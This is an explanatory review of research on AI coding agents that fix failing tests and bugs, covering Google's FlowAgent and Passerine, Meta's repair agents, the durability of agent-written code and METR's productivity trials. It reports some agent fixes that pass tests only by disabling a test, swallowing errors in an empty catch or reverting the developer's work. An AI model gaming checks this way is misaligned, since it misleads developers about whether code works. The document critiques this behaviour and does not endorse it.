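Before the launch, three experienced developers assessed FlowAgent's fixes for 195 randomly chosen failures from 37 teams. They judged 131 of the fixes (67%) correct, though they did not own the code and may have misjudged some. Ziftci and colleagues describe the other 64 fixes as incorrect or not quite correct, so the agent seems to have produced a fix for all 195 failures. In production, it produced a fix for only 54% of the changes it attempted. If 67% of those fixes were also correct, it repaired about 36% of the changes it attempted.

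### From 2.6 million failing changes to 28,554 applied fixes

Google launched FlowAgent across the company in October 2025. These are the published counts since then:

| Stage | Changes | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tests failed | 2,567,829 | |
| FlowAgent attempted a fix | 781,874 | 30.4% |
| FlowAgent produced a fix that passed the tests | 421,818 | 53.9% |
| Google posted the fix | 295,508 | 70.1% |
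| A developer previewed it | 65,069 | 22.0% |
| A developer applied it | 28,554 | 43.9% |

The last row gives three acceptance rates, each with a different denominator. Developers applied 43.9% of the fixes they previewed, which is the closest these counts come to measuring the quality of the fixes. But developers probably previewed the fixes whose explanations looked promising, so the rate for a typical fix could be lower.

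Google's developers applied 9.7% of all posted fixes, or about one in ten. This rate is a better measure of how many unused suggestions the agent shows people than of whether its fixes are correct, because developers never opened 78% of them. Ziftci and colleagues do not explain why, but some developers may have read the agent's explanation and made the repair themselves.

Developers applied FlowAgent's fixes to 1.1% of all changes with failing tests. Of the three rates, this one best shows how much of Google's test repair the agent took over, although its denominator includes many changes that FlowAgent skipped on purpose. None of the three measures lasting repairs, since a developer can apply a fix and then rewrite it before merging.

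Developers applied 59.7% of the fixes they previewed in the Cider editor and 37.8% of those they previewed on the review page. The editor may be a better place to judge a fix, but some developers looked at fixes on the review page first and moved to Cider once they had decided to use them. This would raise Cider's rate even if developers could judge fixes equally well in both places.

### Ten minutes against 27

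FlowAgent has to finish before the developer starts repairing the test by hand. To find out how long that leaves, Ziftci and colleagues analysed a month of changes from September 2025 and found a median of 27.48 minutes between a failure notice and the developer's next version of the change. FlowAgent's median time to a successful fix was 9.85 minutes, and 90% of its successful fixes were ready within 25.83 minutes.

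The gap of almost 18 minutes does not measure time saved. The 27.48 minutes include meetings, lunch and other work, and end at any edit, even one unrelated to the failing test. The agent's time leaves out the minutes a developer spends reading the fix and deciding whether to trust it. The study also has no comparison group of developers without FlowAgent.

The fastest quarter of developers produced a new version within 6.72 minutes, before the agent would typically have finished. FlowAgent discarded 126,310 successful fixes, 30% of those it produced, because the developer had already edited or merged the change. Some might still have helped, since the developer may have edited an unrelated file. One developer told the researchers about a frustrating day of manual debugging. The agent's diagnosis was correct, and seeing it earlier would have saved a lot of time.

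### Fixes that only silenced the test

Ziftci and colleagues also looked at fixes that developers previewed but did not apply. One marked the failing test as ignored, so it no longer ran. Another wrapped a check of a bill's total in a `try` with an empty `catch`, so if calculating the total raised an error, the test discarded the error and passed without checking anything. That change would also hide later bugs in the billing code.

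Other suggestions reversed the developer's own change, which made the test pass again but threw away the work the developer was trying to merge. A milder mistake was a test that accepted any number of messages above two when the right number was exactly three. In cases like that, the suggestion probably showed the developer where to look, even though the developer wrote a different fix.

All of these are plausible patches, and FlowAgent's final check cannot catch them because it only confirms that the tests pass. Ziftci and colleagues write that the agent's instructions clearly forbid disabling tests and reverting changes, but neither rule appears in the prompt they print, where the agent is told to make the modifications needed to fix the failing tests. They plan to add a step that looks for such fixes, but they do not report how common these fixes are.

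The researchers interviewed nine developers from nine groups, all volunteers who had opened or applied at least one fix. Several praised the agent for handling tedious work, especially updating tests full of mocks (stand-ins for real components). Others said the agent's explanation saved them from searching through logs. Three described fixes that were wrong or irrelevant.

Some developers typed out a correct fix by hand to match their own style or avoid conflicts with edits they already had open. The count of applied fixes therefore misses some of the agent's useful work. The interviews cannot show how much, because the sample did not include people who ignored FlowAgent entirely.

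### Meta's agent works on tests that are already broken

Meta's Engineering Agent starts later, after a merged change has broken a test. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes how a bot traces the failure to a particular change and assigns it to an engineer. The agent then writes a fix, which must pass the broken test, a language-model judge and the normal CI checks before an engineer sees it.

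Between February and April 2025, the agent published 1,589 fixes. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and merged 405, which is 25.5% of those published and 31.5% of those reviewed.

The judge improved the selection only a little. Meta's engineers had labelled 244 of the agent's patches, 57 as acceptable and 187 as unacceptable. The judge rejected 72 of the unacceptable patches but also 11 of the acceptable ones. That left 46 acceptable patches among 161, raising the acceptable share from 23% to 29%. The paper's table swaps the two groups' labels, which makes the judge look much better at recognising good patches than it was.

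Timing was also a problem at Meta. In a sample of 100 comments from engineers, 47 concerned tests that somebody had already fixed or that failed only intermittently, the largest group. In response, Meta began rerunning each test before the agent starts and checking whether an engineer has already attached a fix. It also added a check for patches that mostly undo the original change, the same fault that annoyed Google's developers.

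Another 19 comments described partly correct fixes that were still useful because they pointed to the right file or started a discussion about the underlying problem. In 11, the agent had misunderstood the live system, for example by removing a setting that was still in use. Six engineers had trouble finding anyone who knew the code well enough to review the patch, which may help explain why a fifth of the fixes got no review.

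### Fewer patches, better patches

Google has a separate agent, Passerine, for bugs in its issue tracker. Rondon, Wei and colleagues (*Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, 2025) first tested it on 178 bugs that people had already fixed, with 20 attempts at each. At least one patch passed the tests for 73% of the bugs reported by automated tools, but 43% had a patch that the researchers judged equivalent to the human fix. For bugs reported by people, the figures were 25.6% and 17.9%. These are not acceptance rates, because a developer would not want to read 20 patches to find a good one.

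Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Abstain and Validate*, therefore tried to predict which patches were worth showing. One language model reads only the bug report and skips bugs the agent will probably fail to fix. After the agent writes a patch, another model call lists what a correct fix should do, and a further call judges the patch against that list and produces a confidence score. They tested these filters on 174 human-reported bugs, counting a patch as successful if it passed a hidden test. The last column is calculated from the other two and assumes one patch per bug.

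| Filter | Bugs left | Chance that one patch succeeds | Bugs fixed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | 20 |
| Skip unpromising bug reports | 39 | 21% | 8 |
| Also reject patches judged wrong | 33 | 29% | 10 |
| Also keep only the top quarter of patches by score | 25 | 35% | 9 |
| Also keep only the top tenth by score | 12 | 53% | 6 |

A company can raise its acceptance rate considerably by filtering patches more strictly before review, without improving the agent. With no filter, a reviewer would read about nine patches for each good one. The strictest filter would cut that to about two, but the agent would fix roughly 6 bugs instead of 20. Which setting is better depends on how long reviewers take to reject a bad patch.

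The strictest filter also helped with null pointer bugs, which crash a program when it tries to use a missing value. In a set of 198 such bugs from live use, the filter raised the chance that a patch was acceptable from 38% to 62%. Code owners judged the patches they had reviewed, and the researchers judged the rest.

Filtering can also discard the patches reviewers would prefer. Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026) report in *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* that Google's code owners strongly prefer a fix that comes with a test reproducing the bug. Passerine sends reviewers at most one patch per bug, and its selection method tended to pass over patches with tests. It chose the version of the fix that the agent had written most often and broke ties in favour of shorter patches. Because tests vary more than fixes, patches with tests rarely matched each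 other, and they were also longer.

### Who sees the fix, and when

The clearest evidence that placement matters comes from a randomised trial of another Meta tool, MetaMateCR, which writes a fix when a reviewer's comment asks for a code change. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviews took over 5% longer when reviewers could see the AI's fixes, because they stopped to check them. The slowdown disappeared in a second trial, in which Meta showed the fixes to the author of the change and collapsed them for reviewers. The trials did not show that the tool made reviews faster.

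Bloomberg, the financial data company, reported the highest acceptance rate. Its engineers accepted 74.56% of the fixes suggested by its B-Assist tool, sometimes after editing them (Williams, Mechtaev and colleagues, 2023, *User-Centric Deployment of Automated Program Repair at Bloomberg*). B-Assist places its suggestions inside pull requests that engineers already have open, and only on or near the lines they have changed.

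That figure comes from interviews, not daily work. Eleven engineers each said what they would do with the same ten example fixes. Three of the examples came from existing problems in Bloomberg's code, and the researchers created the other seven. Everyone accepted the four fixes that dealt with formatting or missing dependencies. The acceptance rate for the other six was 58%. The fixes came from conventional code analysers and template-based tools, so the results don't show how often engineers accept fixes from AI agents.

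In day-to-day use, engineers accepted only 5% to 8% of the pull requests that a different Bloomberg tool opened to remove old feature switches. Williams and colleagues attribute the low rate largely to fixes arriving out of context. The contrast is suggestive, but the two tools made different kinds of changes, and agreeing to a fix in an interview is easier than merging it.

| System | Who sees the fix, and when | Accepted |
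|---|---|---|
| FlowAgent | Author of a change, minutes after a test fails | 9.7% of posted fixes, 43.9% of previewed fixes |
| Engineering Agent | Engineer responsible for a broken test, after the merge | 25.5% of published fixes, 31.5% of reviewed fixes |
| MetaMateCR | Author of a change, after a reviewer's comment | 19.7% of comments that asked for a code change |
| Passerine, null pointer bugs | Code owner or researcher, after a crash report | 38% of patches, 62% with the strictest filter |
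| B-Assist | Interviewees, shown ten examples | 74.56% of answers |

Developers applied a smaller share of FlowAgent's posted fixes than Meta's engineers merged from the Engineering Agent, even though FlowAgent reaches the person who knows the change best, soon after the failure. One likely reason is that a FlowAgent fix is an optional notice, and the developer can repair the test without opening it, whereas the Engineering Agent's fix arrives as a change for somebody to review. Among the fixes that people opened or reviewed, FlowAgent had the higher acceptance rate, though applying a fix is a smaller commitment than merging it.

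Employees of the companies that built these tools wrote or co-wrote all the studies, and outsiders cannot check the private code and data behind them. Those employees also chose the denominators, so readers learn little from a headline rate without the full set of counts. Google was unusually helpful in publishing results for every stage of FlowAgent, including those that make it look bad.

Another Google team works on the compiler that prepares AI programs for the company's own chips. In *XLA from the Trenches* (2026), the team reports resolving more than 142 bugs, most of which made programs produce wrong numbers without raising an error. To limit which patches people see, other agents first look for faults in each patch and the system ranks the bug's severity. Only engineers who have volunteered receive the patches.

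The team also makes its agents write small patches with a minimal failing test, even where a larger redesign might be better, so that a reviewer can confirm within seconds that the bug is real. In its experience, a false alarm rate of even 5% makes engineers stop paying attention. The team does not report how many patches the volunteers turned down, so an acceptance rate cannot be calculated from its 142 resolved bugs.

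## How often do merged agent changes need fixing again?

About one merged agent change in 27 got a follow-up fix within 30 days, compared with about one human change in 43. These figures come from the study that checked most carefully whether the later change repaired the earlier one. Other researchers have used different measures, such as how long code stays unchanged, and agents did better in some of their results.

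### Linking a merged change to its fix

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, started with 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 merged human ones. Both sets came from AIDev's projects with at least 500 stars and covered roughly the first half of 2025. For each merged request, they searched for a later one that:

- entered the same project within 30 days
- had AIDev's label for a bug fix
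- changed at least one of the same files, not counting changelogs and other files that nearly every change touches.

Two requests can meet these conditions and still be unrelated, so two of the researchers labelled 50 pairs by hand, and Claude Opus 4.8 classified the other 4,716. When one researcher rechecked a sample, 54 of the 60 pairs that the model had classified as direct fixes were correct.

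Among the 4,505 agent merges with a full 30 days of data, 22.9% had a later bug fix in one of the same files, but only 4.5% had a fix that passed this check. The search missed fixes that took longer than 30 days, changed different files or carried another label. It would also miss many silent failures, which can go unnoticed for months.

### What 1.62 times the odds means

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agent and human code using only merges from the period that both sets covered, which left 2,012 agent requests and 4,063 human ones.

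| | Merged | Fixed within 30 days | Probability of a fix | Odds of a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 2,012 | 74 | 74 ÷ 2,012 = 3.68% | 74 ÷ 1,938 = 0.038 |
| People | 4,063 | 95 | 95 ÷ 4,063 = 2.34% | 95 ÷ 3,968 = 0.024 |

The odds of a fix are the number of requests with a fix divided by the number without one, whereas the probability divides by all requests. From these totals, the agents' odds are 1.59 times the human odds. Comparing requests only within the same project, across the 218 projects that had both agent and human requests, gives a ratio of 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

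An agent's change was about 1.6 times as likely to need a fix as a human's. The odds ratio of 1.62 can be read this way because fixes are rare, which makes odds and probabilities almost the same. If half of all human changes needed a fix, the same odds ratio would mean that 62% of agent changes did, not 81%. The difference in this study is about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merged requests.

### Cheap repair or hidden rework?

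The same agent that wrote the original change opened 69.6% of the 263 verified fixes to agent changes, people opened 27.4% and other agents opened the rest. "The same agent" means the same product, so one developer's Codex might have fixed what another developer's Codex wrote.

These repairs may have taken little work. Half of the fixes arrived within a week, and a developer who notices a fault soon after merging may need to write only a sentence to get it fixed. But someone usually has to notice the fault and check the second change, and users may run into the bug in the meantime. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did not measure any of this time. The repair also counts as another merged bug fix, so an agent that corrects its own mistakes can raise its merge rate.

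The 69.6% is probably too high. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for fixes only within their two sets of requests, and AIDev contains only a sample of human requests. Their human requests also end on 28 June 2025, a month before the agents', so the search would have missed many fixes by people. Copilot had no verified fixes in the shared period, which suggests that its 95% rate of fixing its own changes depends heavily on the later weeks. The search probably also missed some fixes to human code, since people write most of those. If so, the true odds ratio is lower than 1.62.

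Studies that follow a project's whole history find that people do most of the repair work. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and found that people made more than half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found that people made most of the changes to agent code under every counting method it used.

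### How long agent-written lines last

Xia and Miller followed each new line until a later change edited or deleted it. Overall, agent and human lines changed at similar rates, but bug fixes changed 4.0% of agent lines within 180 days, compared with 2.7% of human lines. After adjusting for project and file type, they estimated a 49% higher rate of corrections (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts) for agent code. Their study supports the finding on follow-up fixes and covers more recent agents.

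*Will It Survive?* (Rahman and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged requests in 215 AIDev projects, counting changes made for any reason. By the end of 2025, 28.0% of agent lines and 34.5% of human lines had changed. Within the same project, agent lines changed at a 17% lower rate than human lines (a hazard ratio of 0.83), though there was no difference in the first two weeks. The result holds when every request counts equally. When every line counts equally, a few very large requests dominate and the difference is no longer statistically significant.

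An earlier version of the study reported that bug fixes made up a larger share of the changes to agent code. In the revised version the shares are 35.6% for agent code and 32.5% for human code, which Rahman and Shihab treat as almost the same. Lines can also last because nobody has noticed what is wrong with them, as with the code-quality problems Liu and colleagues traced in AI-written commits.

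### Removed functions, reverts and breaking changes

Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, counted the functions and classes that later changes removed. Those written by agents were removed more often than those written by humans (7.33% versus 4.10%) and sooner, after a median of 3 days versus 34. The medians cover only the functions and classes that were removed. About 93% of those written by agents remained, and fewer than 4% were removed within three days.

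Pham and Ghaleb suggest that agents do more documentation and testing, where code changes quickly. In one documentation pull request, an agent added a function that another pull request removed two days later. Their method, which searches the text of each change for definitions, may also count a renamed function as removed. Such choices can affect results substantially. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) found that counting moved and rewritten lines as deleted cut the measured median life of a line in 120 TypeScript projects from 3.0 years to 1.3.

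Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Code Doesn’t Stick*, found that 2.66% of 33,580 agent requests contained at least one commit that undid an earlier change. The rate ranged from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot. In a sample of 500 such commits, the main causes were side effects and overengineering (22.3%) and code that did not work correctly (22.1%).

This figure counts requests that contain a reverting commit, and its total appears to include requests that never merged. The agent or a reviewer can also undo something before the merge, so the figure doesn't measure how often projects later threw out merged changes. Codex's merged requests typically have one commit and Copilot's have four, which gives Copilot's more chances to include a revert. Oukay and colleagues' summary gives no human rate. Kraishan's *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares agents with people on reverts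 in the 90 days after a merge. Projects reverted Codex's requests at about half the human rate and Devin's at about 1.3 times it, while the other three agents did not differ clearly from people.

*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) searched Python projects for breaking changes, which can stop other code from working, for example by renaming a function it uses. A tool flagged 3.45% of agents' file changes as breaking, against 7.40% of people's. But agents did worse than people in refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does (6.72% against 4.36%), and in routine upkeep (9.35% against 4.95%).

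The tool uses the structure of the code to detect possible breaks, even if nothing depends on that code. Human requests also changed about 36 relevant files each, compared with about five for agent requests, so people may have been doing larger redesigns with deliberate breaks. The tool would probably miss a function that keeps its name and inputs but stops reporting an error, the kind of change that caused trouble in Patel and colleagues' experiment.

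### Why the results seem to conflict

| Study | What it counts | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Merged requests with a verified fix within 30 days | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| Xia and Miller | Lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Rahman and Shihab | Lines changed for any reason by the end of 2025 | 28.0% | 34.5% |
| Pham and Ghaleb | Functions and classes later removed | 7.33% | 4.10% |
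| Ferdous and colleagues | File changes that might break other code | 3.45% | 7.40% |
| Oukay and colleagues | Requests containing a reverting commit | 2.66% | Not given |

Most of these results can be true together. Agent code could need more corrections and still change less overall if people extend or reorganise their own code more often. It could also break fewer connections to other code but contain more mistakes inside each function.

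Some of the disagreement comes from the methods. Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of the line-survival analysis on the same data. For Devin, 15 of the 22 versions comparing code across projects showed agent lines changing sooner when the analysis treated every line as independent. Only three did when it allowed for lines in the same project changing together, no more than random labels would produce. They also found that Xia and Miller's result on corrections depends on how researchers identify corrections.

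Agents and people also do different mixes of work. In Rahman and Shihab's data, bug fixes made up 41.3% of requests from the agents that developers supervise most closely, mainly Copilot and Codex, and 35.0% of human requests. Projects differ even more, so comparisons within a project are more reliable than the pooled comparisons that both Pham and Ghaleb, and Ferdous and colleagues, used.

None of these studies fully accounts for who wrote each change. Developers may give agents the easier jobs, and the studies again count unlabelled AI code as human-written. Watanabe and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developers but did not follow them after the merge.

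### Do merged bug fixes last?

Two of the studies report bug fixes separately, and agents do better in both. Rahman and Shihab found that lines in fixes from the closely supervised agents changed at 0.75 times the rate of lines in human fixes (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.98). Ferdous and colleagues flagged 2.69% of the agents' file changes in bug fixes as possible breaks, compared with 5.32% of the human ones.

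However, neither study checked whether the original bug came back. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked whether later changes were repairs, but did not separate merged bug fixes from new features and other work. The most direct evidence is still Qi and colleagues' test of 30 merged performance fixes, 12 of which fell short. It is unknown how often merged agent fixes for ignored errors fail.

### How an unnoticed mistake spreads

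Counting follow-up fixes also misses the harm that a mistake does before anyone finds it. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested this by giving agents chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request went like this:

1. The agent received a written request and the code as its previous request had left it, with no memory of the earlier conversation.
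2. It edited and tested the code, then submitted it when it judged the work done.
3. Hidden tests, based on those the project's developers had written, checked the result. The agent did not learn the outcome.
4. The next request arrived, even if the last one had failed.

The ten models completed an average of 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the 280 chains. A chain counted as complete if the final code passed every hidden test. Much of that drop is expected, since a model with a 95% chance of success on each request has only about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of succeeding 20 times in a row. The chain score was higher than 36% partly because agents sometimes repaired an earlier mistake.

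But the mistakes also made later requests harder. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code. Some of that gap arose because hard requests tend to follow other hard requests, so Cuadron and Gupta gave the agents the same requests starting from the developers' own code, and the failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points lower. When the earlier code had passed its tests, it made little difference whether an agent or a person had written it.

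GPT-6 Astra's success rate on requests fell as the number of failing earlier requests rose, from 93.9% with none to 89.4% with one, 78.3% with two and 69.1% with three or more.

Suppose an agent working on the shop writes the address function with the empty `catch` and reports it finished. The next request is for a page listing each customer's past address changes. The agent's code adds an entry whenever the function finishes, so the page lists addresses that the server never received. Fixing the `catch` later would not remove the false entries.

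The agents rarely noticed such mistakes because their own tests had passed. When they reviewed finished code, they judged correctly whether it worked only 53% of the time. A single message saying "verification failed", followed by one repair attempt, raised chain completion from 51% to 59%. After an agent had repaired a mistake, the next request failed no more often than it would have on correct code. However, the repairs also broke working tests, raising the share of chains in which this happened by 3 to 9 points.

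Cuadron and Gupta deliberately left out human review, so BOBA's results overstate the problem for projects where someone checks each change. Xia and Miller found a similar but weaker pattern in real projects. For every additional 10 percentage points of requests that a project merged without review, later changes reached its agent-written lines about 6% faster relative to its human-written ones. Projects that skip review may differ in other ways, and the six project characteristics they tested explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

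## Do developers finish debugging sooner with AI?

No published experiment appears to have timed developers debugging with the strongest agents of 2026. The three experiments on debugging itself were tiny and used weaker models, and in two of them the people with AI did worse. A larger trial of general software work found that AI slowed experienced developers down in early 2025. Its follow-up suggests that AI had begun to save them time by the end of that year, though nobody could properly measure how much.

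Google's timing of FlowAgent does not fill the gap, because no group of developers worked without the agent.

### Nine bugs and a prover

Most studies judge a fix by tests, which a plausible but wrong patch can pass. Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, instead used a prover, a program that checks mathematically whether code meets its written specification. They gave volunteers up to two hours to repair nine small programs written in Eiffel, each with one bug. In one program, a routine for recognising prime numbers kept going after it found a divisor.

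The researchers randomly assigned 29 volunteers to work with or without AI. The AI group could chat with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and neither group could use a search engine. Four volunteers, all in the AI group, never took part, which left 10 people with AI and 15 without.

Participants without AI solved more of the bugs and submitted fewer wrong fixes. Those with AI seemed to solve some easier bugs faster, but none of them solved the hardest one. Huang and colleagues watched about 50 hours of screen recordings and saw several participants fall into what they call a hallucination loop. The model suggested a fix that looked reasonable, the prover rejected it, and the participant kept trying variations of an idea that had been wrong from the start. An average time for solved bugs leaves out the hours lost this way.

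Programmers with less than five years' experience did clearly better with the model than without it, while more experienced programmers did somewhat worse with it.

With 25 participants, a few strong programmers in one group could have produced most of these differences, so Huang and colleagues ran no statistical tests. Participants also had to copy code and error messages between the chat window and the prover by hand. A coding agent would run the prover itself and respond to each rejection, so this experiment was more a test of advice from a weak model than of an agent.

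### Finding the change that caused a bug

If a program worked last month and fails today, a developer can look for the change that broke it. Git, the tool that most projects use to record their history, has a command called bisect for this. The developer tests the version halfway between one that works and a later one that fails, then repeats this in the half that contains the break. Each test halves the number of changes left, so searching 1,000 changes takes about ten tests. But a test that fails at random can send the search into the wrong half.

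In *Time Travel*, Wang and Hong (2025) had a language model read the code changes at each step and judge whether they had caused the faulty behaviour. Seven developers each debugged one problem by hand and a different one with the tool. They reported an average reduction of 45.6% in debugging time.

That is the largest saving in any of these debugging experiments, and it comes from only 14 sessions. Each developer's two bugs were different, so an easier bug in the AI session would look like time saved. Wang and Hong give no margin of error. They recruited developers from their own team who had never worked on the code, partly because they were keen to adopt new technology. A tool that explains changes probably helps people new to the code more than it helps a project's maintainer.

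The tool was weakest on error handling. In a separate test of 31 searches, OpenAI's o1-mini completed 23 without a wrong step but failed all four that involved a change to error handling. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which the researchers had trained on examples of such searches, got two of those four right. (The paper gives this model's total as 25, but its results by category add up to 26.) Wang and Hong suggest that error-handling changes are hard to spot because they often occur without related edits around them. For example, deleting the status check from the shop's address function changes only one line.

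### Eight planted errors in a robot program

The most recent experiment, *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026), did use an agent. The researchers spent two days with four experienced programmers of industrial robots at AKE Technologies, a German company. Company rules forbid sending customers' code to outside services, so the agent, Claude Code, used an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, running on an on-site server.

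One of the six tasks was to find and fix eight errors that the team leader had planted in a program, two in its syntax and six in its logic, within 30 minutes. The developers who used the agent on the first day worked without it on the second, on a new version of the task, and the others did the reverse. One developer missed the second day. These totals combine both days:

| | With the agent (3 sessions) | Without (4 sessions) |
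|---|---|---|
| Average time | 29 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Syntax errors fixed | 4 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Logic errors fixed | 5 of 18 | 19 of 24 |

Practice probably explains part of the gap, because the two fastest sessions without the agent came on the second day. The agent also couldn't see the simulator in which the engineers watch the robot move, and it had to work in a language that only robot programmers use. A frontier model fixing a web app would have a much easier task.

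On the first day, the two developers who debugged with the agent took longer and left more errors in the code than the two who worked without it, but they rated the task easier.

### METR's trial of early 2025

A larger study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025), found the same gap between how the work felt and how long it took. It was a randomised controlled trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The result is dated because the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than today's models, but the study remains the most careful measurement of its kind.

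The developers worked on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed real tasks, normally of two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers recorded their active working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

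The measure of AI's effect was:

```
S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1
```

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), so a task that would have taken 100 minutes without it took about 119.

The raw averages give a larger slowdown, 34%. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI against 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

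```
log(time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast without AI)
```

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, so *b* is the difference between tasks with and without AI access at the same forecast difficulty. Converting *b* back from logarithms (e^b − 1) gives the 19%.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut it by 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI felt as if it had taken 80 minutes with it, but actually took 119.

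The trial does not report a result for debugging. Developers labelled each task as a bug fix, new feature, exploration or refactoring, but Becker and colleagues do not give the slowdown for each label. Those figures would be very imprecise anyway, because the confidence interval is already wide for all 246 tasks together.

### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues had people label what the developers were doing in 74 usable screen recordings. With AI allowed, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them, and were idle somewhat more. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw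 the changes away and solved it without AI.

The maintainer of jsdom, a project that imitates a web browser in JavaScript, also took part and later described the work task by task. Writing a large batch of tests with AI took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of the expected hour, and fixing a performance problem took just over 4 hours instead of 30 minutes. The agent kept ignoring the project's conventions, even with examples in neighbouring folders, and got stuck in loops over simple formatting errors. The maintainer found steering the agent more fun than typing out repetitive work, but did not think it was faster.

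Two overruns do not prove that AI caused the delay, because forecasts were sometimes too long and sometimes too short, both with and without AI. One bug fix without AI took 6 minutes instead of the forecast 20. The trial's average is therefore better evidence than any single task.

The slowdown was smaller for types of task that developers had less experience with. Several developers praised AI for explaining an unfamiliar tool or finding a part of their own project they did not know existed. Debugging often takes developers into unfamiliar code, so AI may help more there than in the trial as a whole. But the subgroups were small, and Becker and colleagues warn against reading much into them.

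### The follow-up and its minus sign

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February, and they are shown here next to the first trial's. A minus sign means tasks took less time with AI.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
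|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers were therefore faster with AI. METR calls their result "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown, and secondary accounts have got it wrong. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes the original group's estimate as "essentially unchanged", when it had changed from a slowdown to a speedup.

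An 18% cut in time means about 22% more work per hour (1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22). However, the confidence intervals for both groups in the second trial include zero, so neither result rules out AI having no effect. METR thinks its developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of what they said in interviews, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

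### Why the second trial probably understates the gain

METR's trial randomly ruled out AI for about half of the tasks, and by late 2025 more developers were refusing to take part on those terms. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. Those who refused were probably the ones who expected the most from AI, so the trial was more likely to miss the developers with the largest gains.

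Developers who did join the study could still hold back tasks, and 30% to 50% of them told METR they had. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer at the online shop has two bugs, and each would take 100 minutes to fix by hand. With an agent, one takes 95 minutes and the other takes 20. AI cuts the total from 200 minutes to 115, a saving of 42.5%. If she leaves the second bug out of the trial because she dreads having to fix it by hand, the trial would measure a saving of only 5%.

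Some developers also didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest tasks, the average time without AI would look too short, which would again make AI look less useful.

This argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI will speed up. Their forecasts in the first trial were badly wrong, but mainly about the average effect. The slowdown shrank steadily as the predicted saving grew, and it disappeared on tasks where developers expected AI to save at least a third of the time. Leaving out such tasks would therefore hide real gains.

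A reanalysis of the second trial's data found an effect in the same direction. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 6% time saving across all tasks. The saving was 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most saved about 25%.

TFD then assumed that half of the relevant work was missing from the trial and would have shown gains near the top of that range, which gave an overall saving of about 20%. TFD acknowledges that this is a rough illustration. It tried different cut-offs before settling on one hour, leaning towards a value that produced a bigger contrast, and the analysis has no margins of error.

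### What parallel work does to the clock

Time was also hard to measure in the second trial, because developers had begun to work on other tasks while an agent ran. Suppose an agent works on the shop's address bug for 30 minutes while the developer reviews a colleague's change, and she then spends 10 minutes checking the fix. She could log either 40 minutes or 10 minutes for the bug.

Suppose a developer reviews other code for 30 of the 40 minutes it takes to fix a bug with an agent. If she logs 40 minutes for the bug and 30 for the review, she counts the same half hour twice, and the agent looks slower than it was. If she logs only 10 for the bug, she probably leaves out the time lost switching between jobs, and the agent looks faster than it was. Some developers told METR they found it hard to report their time for this reason. Unlike with the missing tasks, it isn't obvious whether these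 errors make agents look faster or slower overall.

A single figure for "debugging time" can't cover both how long a fix takes and how much of that time the developer spends on it. The difference matters for debugging in particular, because an agent can often reproduce a fault and run the tests unattended. If a fix takes 40 minutes but only 10 minutes of the developer's time, a customer waiting for it cares about the full 40, while the company paying the developer cares more about the 10.

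### How fast developers feel in 2026

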